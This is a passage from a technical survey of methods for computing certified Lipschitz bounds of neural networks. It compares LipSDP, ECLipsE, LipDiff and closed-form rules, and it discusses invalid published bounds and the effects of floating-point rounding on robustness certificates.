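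On the same laptop, LipSDP-Neuron finished within 15 minutes only on networks with up to about 2,000 hidden neurons. More memory doesn't raise this limit by much. On a server with 528 GB, LipSDP ran out of memory on a network whose matrix had 4,021 rows.

### Splitting the network into blocks

Another way to save time is to apply LipSDP to blocks of layers and multiply the bounds, as Fazlyab and colleagues did with their 500-layer network. By the operation-count formula above, $n/b$ blocks of $b$ layers take on the order of $nb^3m^4$ operations. That is fewer than LipSDP needs for the whole network, but still $b^3$ times as many as ECLipsE needs.

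The bound tightens as the blocks get longer. If every layer is its own block, the bound reduces to the norm product. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* splits LipSDP this way into an independent program for each layer, and the optimum of each program is $\sigma_{\max}^2(W_k)$.

ECLipsE also divides the work by layer, but it passes the matrix $M_k$ from one layer to the next, while splitting into blocks passes on only a single number. ECLipsE's bounds are slightly tighter as a result. On a network with 50 layers of 200 neurons, ECLipsE gave 0.773 times the norm product and LipSDP-Neuron in blocks gave 0.785, and both took 23 minutes. With 300 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Layer in blocks took 10 minutes to reach 0.899, while ECLipsE-Fast reached 0.897 in 1.3 seconds. There is therefore little reason to use blocks for plain feedforward networks.

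In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues use the pattern of zeros in the LipSDP matrix to obtain a sparser problem with the same optimum.

### LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem

General-purpose solvers need a lot of memory because they enforce the matrix inequality at every step. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, replace the inequality with a penalty. In their formulation, a network with one output has the certified bound $\zeta/2$ if a certain matrix $C$, which depends linearly on $\zeta$ and the multipliers, has no positive eigenvalue. Their method, EP-LipSDP (for exact penalty), minimises

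$$\zeta+\rho\,\max\big(0,\lambda_{\max}(C)\big),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The only remaining constraints are that the unknowns are nonnegative, so gradient steps of the kind used to train networks can solve the problem.

The penalty weight $\rho$ has to be large enough that violating the inequality never pays. To find such a value, the 2024 paper adds constraints that are already implied: when the input changes by at most 1, neuron $j$ of layer $k$ changes by at most the length of its row of weights times the norms of all earlier weight matrices. If $a_{kj}$ is the square of this limit, then

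$$\rho=2+\sum_{k,j}a_{kj}$$

is enough, and the minimum equals the LipSDP-Neuron optimum.

The search can also stop at any step and still give a certified bound. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of the current $C$ is $\alpha>0$. Raising $\zeta$ by $\rho\alpha$, and some of the other unknowns by $\alpha$, subtracts $\alpha$ from every eigenvalue of $C$, which makes the point feasible. The new $\zeta$ equals the old value of the penalised objective, so half that value is a certified bound, as long as the eigenvalue is exact.

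LipDiff, the implementation, starts from multipliers that reproduce the norm product and improves them with Adam, a common training algorithm. During the search, it approximates the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos method, which only needs to multiply $C$ by vectors. This is fast because $C$ consists mostly of zeros. The approximation can be too low, so the published bounds use the exact eigenvalue. The table gives the bounds for one class score of three image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

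| Network | Norm product | LipSDP | LipDiff | LipDiff from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 5.89 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 2,201.66 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 1,731.82 |

Wang and colleagues (2024) also bounded AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, by splitting it into sub-networks and applying LipDiff to them. The resulting bound was 73 percent below the norm product. Splitting the network helped here because the whole network was too large for any method based on LipSDP.

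LipDiff still needs a lot of memory. In the published figures, memory use grows with the square of the number of rows, from 118 MB for 1,041 rows to 2.6 GB for 4,021 and 60 GB for 22,529. The paper, however, describes the growth as roughly linear in the size of the matrix. Memory use probably grows faster than that because the program also stores the full matrix, including zeros, to compute the exact eigenvalue.

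### Why LipDiff failed in one study and led in another

Xu and Sivaranjani summarise the values that LipDiff returned on their random networks as 10 to 100 times the norm product for moderate networks and $10^4$ to $10^6$ times for networks with 50 layers. Their tables are more mixed. For 80 neurons per layer and 20 to 75 layers, the factor ranged from 1.7 to 156. The 50-layer networks gave these results:

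| Neurons per layer | Norm product | LipDiff's value divided by the norm product |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.7 | 119,000 |
| 40 | 260.8 | 2,635,000 |
| 60 | 0.013 | 23 |
| 80 | 0.057 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 46.5 | 10,600 |

Xu and Sivaranjani don't give a cause or say how they set LipDiff up. If LipDiff starts from the norm product's multipliers, its first value is the norm product. A worse result therefore means that it started from other multipliers or that later steps raised the bound. In the 2024 paper's own tests, a random start gave bounds 89 and 49 times the norm product on the two convolutional networks, which is similar to the failures on moderate networks. The published algorithm can also finish above its starting value, because it returns its last value, which need not be its lowest.

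The three worst failures in the table also have large norm products. The following explanation is derived from the published formulas and is not a reported finding. In LipDiff's formulation, the starting multipliers of the last hidden layer equal $\sigma_{\max}^2(W_{l+1})$ divided by the norm product. The random networks had layer norms between 0.4 and 1.8, so these multipliers were at most 0.012 on the network with 40 neurons per layer and at most 0.07 on the other two. Adam's first step changes each unknown by about the step size, regardless of the gradient's size, and the 2024 paper used initial step sizes of 0.04 to 0.06. A step of that size would change the multipliers by most of their value or more, which can easily violate the matrix inequality. On the two milder failures, the same multipliers were at least 2.8, so the step would have been small in comparison.

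A large norm product also increases the penalty for a violation. The penalty weight $\rho$ is at least the square of the norm product of the hidden layers, which is more than 20,000 for the network with 40 neurons per layer.

If this is the cause, a simple remedy is to divide every weight matrix by its largest singular value, run LipDiff, and multiply the result by the norm product. The result is still a valid bound because dividing a weight matrix by a positive number divides the LipSDP bound by the same number. After this rescaling, all the starting multipliers are 1, and $\rho$ is at most 2 plus the number of hidden neurons. Neither study reports trying this. Whatever the cause, LipDiff would not return a bound above the norm product if it started there, computed the eigenvalue exactly, and kept the lowest value found. It could also start from the best closed-form certificate, which is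 already tighter than the norm product.

LipDiff did much better in Wang and colleagues' (2026) study of feedback loops, where it led to the smallest gains of any Lipschitz method on every network it could handle. Wang and colleagues don't report LipDiff's settings or how they drew the weights of the synthetic networks, so we can't tell from the two studies whether the networks or the tuning made the difference. Bin Hu co-wrote both the LipDiff paper and the 2026 study, so experience with tuning may have helped.

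### How the feedback-loop study works

The 2026 study considers a network connected to a linear system, called the plant, and to a block of uncertain components. A disturbance enters the loop, and the study aims to bound the incremental gain from that disturbance to an output that measures performance. Differences are measured by their root-sum-square over time.

The most precise test puts the plant and all the network's layers into one matrix inequality, which grows with depth as LipSDP's does. The small-gain test uses only the network's Lipschitz bound $\sqrt{\gamma}$, through the inequality $\|\Delta\xi\|^2-\|\Delta w\|^2/\gamma\ge0$, where $\xi$ is the network's input and $w$ is its output.

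Wang and colleagues allow a more general inequality,

$$-\Delta\xi^{\mathsf T}Y_1\Delta\xi-2\,\Delta\xi^{\mathsf T}Y_3\Delta w-\Delta w^{\mathsf T}Y_2\Delta w\ \ge\ 0 ,$$

whose three matrices can give different weights to different input and output directions. The small-gain test is the case $Y_1=-I$, $Y_2=I/\gamma$ and $Y_3=0$. They prove that, with the best matrices, nothing is lost compared with the most precise test. To look for good ones, they fix a target gain and repeat three steps:

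1. With $Y_1$ fixed, run a Lipschitz method such as GC or ECLipsE on all layers except the last, and keep its multipliers. A change of input coordinates accounts for $Y_1$.
2. With $Y_1$ and these multipliers fixed, solve a small semidefinite program for $Y_2$, $Y_3$ and the last layer's multipliers.
3. With all multipliers, $Y_2$ and $Y_3$ fixed, solve another small program for a better $Y_1$.

The search stops when it certifies the target or after ten rounds. Failing to certify the target does not prove that it is unachievable. The third step never worsens the gain, but the next round can, because the Lipschitz method in the first step does not optimise the gain. The two programs depend on the plant and the widths of the last two layers, but not on depth.

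### What the study found

The synthetic networks had 20 to 5,000 layers of 50 neurons, with plants of one and five dimensions. The third plant was a spacecraft docking with another, with thrusters whose strength was uncertain by 5 percent. For this plant, a trained network with two layers of 256 neurons and two outputs corrected a standard linear controller. Each cell in the table gives the certified gain from the small-gain test, then the gain from the alternating update.

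| Lipschitz method | 1-D plant, 100 layers | 1-D plant, 5,000 layers | 5-D plant, 100 layers | Docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP-LipSDP | 7.35 / 6.49 | out of memory | 9.72 / 7.98 | 1.79 / 1.23 |
| ECLipsE | 7.67 / 6.74 | over 1 hour | 10.81 / 8.18 | 1.96 / 1.38 |
| GC | 9.47 / 7.88 | 7.61 / 6.92 | 11.40 / 8.75 | 2.08 / 1.46 |
| GCS | 9.86 / 8.12 | 7.61 / 6.92 | 11.50 / 8.89 | 2.08 / 1.46 |
| Shift | 14.42 / 10.28 | 9.53 / 7.98 | 11.74 / 9.09 | 2.01 / 1.45 |
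| SN | 14.74 / 10.32 | 10.61 / 8.52 | 12.45 / 9.20 | 2.10 / 1.48 |

These numbers are closed-loop gains, not Lipschitz bounds. A smaller Lipschitz bound never gives a larger gain in the small-gain test, so both measures rank the methods in the same order, but the differences in gain aren't proportional to the differences in Lipschitz bound. For example, in the one-dimensional system $x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+f(x_t)+d_t$, where $L$ is the certified bound of $f$, the gain from the disturbance $d$ to $x$ is at most $1/(0.5-L)$. Lowering $L$ from 0.45 to 0.40 halves this limit from 20 to 10, while lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 hardly changes it. SN's gain of 14.74 is 56 percent larger than GC's 9.47, but its Lipschitz bound need not be 56 percent larger.

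The most precise test ran out of memory beyond 60 layers. At 60 layers, it gave a gain of 6.41 for the one-dimensional plant, and the alternating update with EP-LipSDP gave 6.46. For the docking controller, the gains were 1.15 and 1.23, respectively.

Whether improving the Lipschitz method or the test helps more depends on the plant. For the one-dimensional plant at 100 layers, ECLipsE with the simple small-gain test (7.67) beat SN with the alternating update (10.32). For the five-dimensional plant, SN with the alternating update (9.20) beat even EP-LipSDP with the small-gain test (9.72).

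Among the closed-form rules, GC gave the tightest bound on the synthetic networks and Shift on the trained one, as in Syed and Hu's experiments, whose settings Wang and colleagues followed. Mixed signs put GC at a disadvantage, so its lead at a width of 50 suggests that these synthetic weights also mostly shared a sign.

The docking result also suggests that ECLipsE loses more on trained networks than on random ones, since its gain of 1.96 is closer to Shift's 2.01 than to EP-LipSDP's 1.79.

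### Which method to run

The published timings suggest the following choices for computing a single Lipschitz bound. The limits are for a laptop with 16 GB of memory unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Network | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2,000 hidden neurons in total | LipSDP-Neuron | up to 15 minutes |
| Deeper, with up to about 200 neurons per layer | ECLipsE | 3 minutes for 100 layers of 100; 23 minutes for 50 layers of 200 |
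| Too large for LipSDP, with a matrix of up to about 20,000 rows and an 80 GB graphics processor | LipDiff | 3 minutes to 46 minutes on the two convolutional networks |
| Wider or much deeper, or in need of a bound within seconds | closed-form rules | 16 seconds per run for 50 layers of 1,000 |

The first row follows from a proof that no closed-form rule or ECLipsE certificate can be tighter than the LipSDP-Neuron optimum. The limit of 2,000 neurons depends on the solver and the computer.

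The evidence for placing ECLipsE in the second row comes mainly from random networks of one kind. The two-layer example shows that a formula can give a tighter bound, so it makes sense to run the closed-form rules as well, which adds little time. ECLipsE failed to finish at 5,000 layers because of the one-hour time limit. Its running time grows linearly with depth, and Xu and Sivaranjani's timings suggest it would need roughly 70 minutes for 5,000 layers of 50 neurons.

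LipDiff is the only method here that can approach the LipSDP optimum on networks too large for a general solver, but it needs tuning. The evidence for it is also the most divided, with the two independent sets of results disagreeing by orders of magnitude. If it stores the full matrix, a network with 5,000 layers of 50 neurons would need about 500 GB of memory, which rules it out at that size.

For feedback loops, the alternating update gave a smaller gain than the small-gain test did with any Lipschitz method that finished. Wang and colleagues call the two tests' running times comparable, but they timed only one run at the final gain, not the search that found it by lowering the target in steps as small as 0.01. Someone who needs many such runs may prefer GC or Shift for the search and a slower method for the final certificate.

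## Checking that the smallest number is a valid bound

The smallest number from a sweep is a proven bound only if the method and arithmetic that produced it are both sound. An error that makes one candidate too large does no harm, because the sweep selects a smaller one. But if a bug makes one of 81 runs return zero, the sweep reports zero even if the other 80 are correct.

### Published bounds that turned out to be invalid

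LipSDP-Network, the version of LipSDP with extra multipliers for pairs of neurons, is the clearest case. For two neurons it assumes that

$$(\Delta h_1-\Delta h_2)\big((\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)-(\Delta h_1-\Delta h_2)\big)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, refuted this with a network of two tanh neurons,

$$f(x)=\tanh(1-x)-\tanh(-1-x)-0.5 ,$$

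which closely follows the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Both neurons have the incoming weight $-1$, so $\Delta v_1=\Delta v_2$ for every pair of inputs, and the assumed inequality would force $\Delta h_1=\Delta h_2$. The output would then be constant, and LipSDP-Network accepts any bound above zero. In fact the two biases place the neurons on different parts of the tanh curve, so their outputs change by different amounts. The steepest slope of $f$ is about 0.93. LipSDP-Neuron, worked out by hand, gives a valid bound of 1.00.

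LipSDP-Network can use every multiplier that LipSDP-Neuron can, so its number is never larger than LipSDP-Neuron's. Unless there was a tie, anyone who ran all three versions of LipSDP and kept the smallest number would therefore have reported the one from LipSDP-Network, the invalid version.

The same error affected Chordal-LipSDP, the sparse formulation by Xue and colleagues. Its sparsity parameter $\tau$ allows multipliers for pairs of neurons up to $\tau$ positions apart. The paper presented larger values of $\tau$ as a way to tighten the bound quickly. Xu and Sivaranjani point out that only $\tau=0$, which is LipSDP-Neuron, gives a valid certificate, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote added after publication.

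Xu and Sivaranjani also excluded Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip from their comparison because its result is not a true upper bound. SeqLip splits the network at its activations and maximises a norm over all possible activation slopes in each piece. The exact maximum would give a valid bound, but finding it takes too long for wide layers. A partial search can stop below the maximum and return a number that is too small.

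A more recent example is the randomised training method in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. It replaces the condition $\tau_k I-W_k^{\mathsf T}W_k\succeq0$ (here $\tau_k$ is a squared norm bound for layer $k$) with

$$G_k^{\mathsf T}(\tau_kI-W_k^{\mathsf T}W_k)\,G_k\succeq0$$

for a random matrix $G_k$ with few columns. The paper claims a valid bound "with high probability", which is already weaker than a certificate. The claim also looks doubtful. The new condition tests only directions in a small random subspace, so the smallest $\tau_k$ that satisfies it can never exceed $\sigma_{\max}^2(W_k)$ and is usually below it. Recomputing the norms of the trained weight matrices would settle the matter for any particular network.

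### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

A correct formula can give an invalid bound if the program underestimates a norm. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $W^{\mathsf T}W$, then returns $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ as its estimate of the norm of $W$. This ratio is how much $W$ stretches one vector, so it cannot exceed the true norm, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, and is normally a little less.

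The shortfall can be substantial when many singular values lie close to the largest. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.9, and the starting vector has equal components in all 100 directions. The estimate is 6 percent too low after 10 steps and 0.2 percent too low after 20. These errors compound when the layer norms are multiplied, so an underestimate of 1 percent in each of 100 layers makes the product 63 percent too small.

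Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a worse problem in the software for GloRo, a method that trains classifiers to have large certified radii. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added $10^{-9}$ to each vector's length before normalising it. For layers with very small weights, this made the estimated norm far smaller than the true one. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which left the function essentially unchanged. The software then reported that 98.42 percent of the test images were both correctly classified and robust to changes of size 1.58, but attacks within that size succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

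A second flaw was that rounding could produce a Lipschitz bound of exactly zero for a network with tiny weights. A third flaw, unrelated to the bound, was that the code certified any output whose class scores were all equal, even though such an output is a tie.

### Gram iteration approaches it from above

Gram iteration avoids underestimates by working with the whole matrix instead of one vector. Starting from $A_0=W$, it computes $A_{n}=A_{n-1}^{\mathsf T}A_{n-1}$. Each step squares the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the largest singular value, so

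$$\sigma_{\max}(W)\ \le\ \|A_n\|_F^{1/2^n}$$

after any number of steps. For a matrix of rank $r$, the right-hand side exceeds the true norm by a factor of at most $r^{1/2^{n+1}}$. With $r=100$ and 10 steps, the excess is at most 0.23 percent.

For the example layer $W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, whose norm is 2.2882, the two methods close in from opposite sides.

| Steps | Power iteration from $(0,1)$ | Gram iteration |
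|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 2.4495 |
| 1 | 2.0000 | 2.3003 |
| 2 | 2.2804 | 2.2884 |
| 3 | 2.2881 | 2.2882 |

The matrix entries in Gram iteration grow or shrink very quickly, so an implementation has to rescale each matrix. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), which introduced the method, stresses that the result remains an upper bound only if the implementation undoes the scaling at the end.

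Rounding can still make a Gram bound too small. Tobler and colleagues ruled this out by computing with exact fractions, shortening them at each step and adding the resulting error back to the bound. They proved their program correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, assuming some standard facts about matrix norms. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, the program certified 95.74 percent of the test images, compared with 95.76 percent for the unverified software. The verified program's bounds were almost as tight, but it took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

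Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) removed most of that delay. His version multiplies the matrices in ordinary double precision and adds a proven limit on the rounding error. The CIFAR-10 computation took 19.5 seconds. On the three image classifiers he compared, the norms agreed with the exact-fraction results to within a few parts in $10^{11}$. He checked the theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but not the Python program that implements it.

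Both certifiers use norm products. Verifying a bound from the layer recursion requires a different check.

### Most errors in the layer recursion are harmless

The recursion tolerates errors that would invalidate a norm product. The argument is a derivation from the feasibility condition, not a published result. SN sets every multiplier in layer $k$ to $c/\sigma_{\max}(\Gamma_k)$. If a program underestimates this norm by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the multipliers it uses are those of SN with the constant

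$$\frac{c}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Any constant below 2 is feasible, so the program has only tried a different constant than intended. The proof holds as long as the program computes $M_{k+1}$ from the multipliers it actually used, every $M_k$ is positive definite, and the program does not underestimate the norm in the last step.

The condition holds if the underestimate is less than $1-c/2$. That limit is 50 percent for ECLipsE-Fast, which has $c=1$, 35 percent for SN with $c=1.3$, and 0.5 percent at $c=1.99$. Syed and Hu used 1.99 only for GC and GCS, which compute row sums instead of an iterative norm, but a sweep that raises $c$ that high for SN needs accurate norms.

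A program that ignores a failed condition can return a plausible number. Take $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1 and whose first layer matrix has the largest eigenvalue 5. With $c=1.99$ and a norm 17 percent too low, both multipliers are 0.48. The matrix $M_2$ then has the eigenvalues 0.96 and $-0.19$, but it still has an inverse, and the final formula gives

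$$\sqrt{W_2M_2^{-1}W_2^{\mathsf T}}=\sqrt{0.833}=0.913 .$$

This is below the true constant, and smaller than any valid bound in the sweep.

A Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as $R^{\mathsf T}R$ with $R$ triangular, detects the error because it fails if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. The recursion can use the same factor to solve its equations with $M_k$, so the test adds almost no computing time. A general-purpose matrix inverse would not detect the error.

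Near the limit, rounding could let a matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue pass the test. To prevent this, one can subtract $\delta I$, a small multiple of the identity, from the computed $M_{k+1}$, with $\delta$ at least as large as the possible rounding error, and continue with the reduced matrix if it passes. The reduced matrix is no larger than the exact one in the matrix order, so by the earlier ordering argument the final bound is valid and only slightly looser. For SN, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $M_{k+1}$ is at most $2/(2-c)$, which is 2 for ECLipsE-Fast and 200 at $c=1.99$, so the $\delta$ needed in double precision is normally tiny.

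The last norm needs an upper bound, but the matrix $W_{l+1}M_{l+1}^{-1}W_{l+1}^{\mathsf T}$ has only one row per output. For a digit classifier it is 10 by 10, so Gram iteration takes negligible time.

Only the candidate with the smallest bound needs this careful calculation. All the other runs can use power iteration and single precision, because the final bound's validity does not depend on how a program found the multipliers. If the smallest candidate fails the check, one checks the next smallest. The same procedure works for LipSDP and ECLipsE, whose solvers satisfy the matrix inequality only up to a tolerance, such as the $10^{-6}$ that Xue and colleagues used. One keeps the solver's multipliers, discards its reported optimum, and recomputes the bound with the recursion.

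### The network rounds too

A valid Lipschitz bound applies to the network in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every operation. Its output can jump by a small fixed amount between two arbitrarily close inputs, so the function the computer computes has no Lipschitz constant.

Murray searched for false certificates issued by Tobler and colleagues' verified program. He found them on normally trained networks in single precision, but only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. He found none for the test images at the usual radii of 0.14 to 0.3.

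Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound does not depend on biases. In single precision, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33 percent of the test images correctly, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3, but he found counterexamples for 24 of those. The same alteration produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10.

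A larger Lipschitz bound would not solve this, so Murray adds a separate term. If $L$ bounds how fast the margin between two classes can change, his check requires

$$\text{margin}\ >\ L\,r+E ,$$

where $E$ limits the total rounding error in the margin at the image and at any other input within the radius $r$. On the unaltered MNIST network, this lowered the certified share from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12 to 18.90 percent, and measurements from a double-precision run of the network raised it again to 32.95. In half precision, the method certified nothing.

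The check works with any valid $L$, including one from LipSDP or a closed-form rule. The extra term matters more for tighter bounds, because the slack in a looser bound partly protects the certificate from rounding error. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiably robust networks, notes that some recent training methods also use reduced precision to enforce their Lipschitz constraint, so whether the constant is valid also depends on the arithmetic used in training.

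### Lower bounds show how much is left to gain

One can search for a high lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by starting from many inputs and moving each in a direction that increases the norm of the Jacobian. Power iteration is the right way to estimate this norm, because an underestimate still gives a valid lower bound.

If the search finds a slope larger than the reported certificate, the certificate is wrong. Sampling a few slopes would have shown that LipSDP-Network's bound is invalid on the tanh example. Passing this test doesn't prove that a certificate is valid, because an invalid one can still be larger than every slope the search finds.

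The same lower bound limits how much a better method could improve the certificate. If the certificate is 10 and the search finds a lower bound of 9.5, no method can reduce the certificate by more than 5 percent or enlarge a certified radius by more than about 5 percent. In the control example that requires $L<0.5$, no certificate can pass the test if the lower bound is 0.55, so the remaining options are to retrain the network or use a less conservative test.

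A second lower bound, also derived here from the LipSDP inequality, separates the loss due to the multipliers from the loss due to LipSDP itself. For any diagonal matrices $D_k$ with entries between 0 and 1, every LipSDP certificate is at least

$$\sigma_{\max}(W_{l+1}D_lW_l\cdots D_1W_1) ,$$

because a network with these fixed slopes satisfies every inequality that the proof uses. The slopes need not occur together at any real input. Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison value is the case where every $D_k$ is the identity, so it is always a lower bound on what LipSDP can prove, even where it exceeds the true constant.

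For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the Jacobian search finds 1, but setting the first slope to 1 and the second to 0 gives 2. The best multipliers also give 2, so trying another rule or constant won't reduce the bound. Only a method that uses the biases or a restricted input region can certify a smaller one. For larger networks, one can search for slopes that give a large norm by switching neurons on and off one at a time and keeping each change that raises it.

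For classifiers, attacks serve the same purpose as the Jacobian search. On the MNIST network of Tobler and colleagues, the certified share was 1.72 percentage points below the share that survived their attacks, so a perfect certificate could add at most 1.72 points. On the CIFAR-10 network, Murray certified 46.1 percent of the images in exact arithmetic and showed by attack that 33.4 percent were not robust. A better Lipschitz bound could certify at most the remaining 20.5 percent. Some of those images may not be robust either, because an attack can miss a counterexample just as a search can miss the steepest point.
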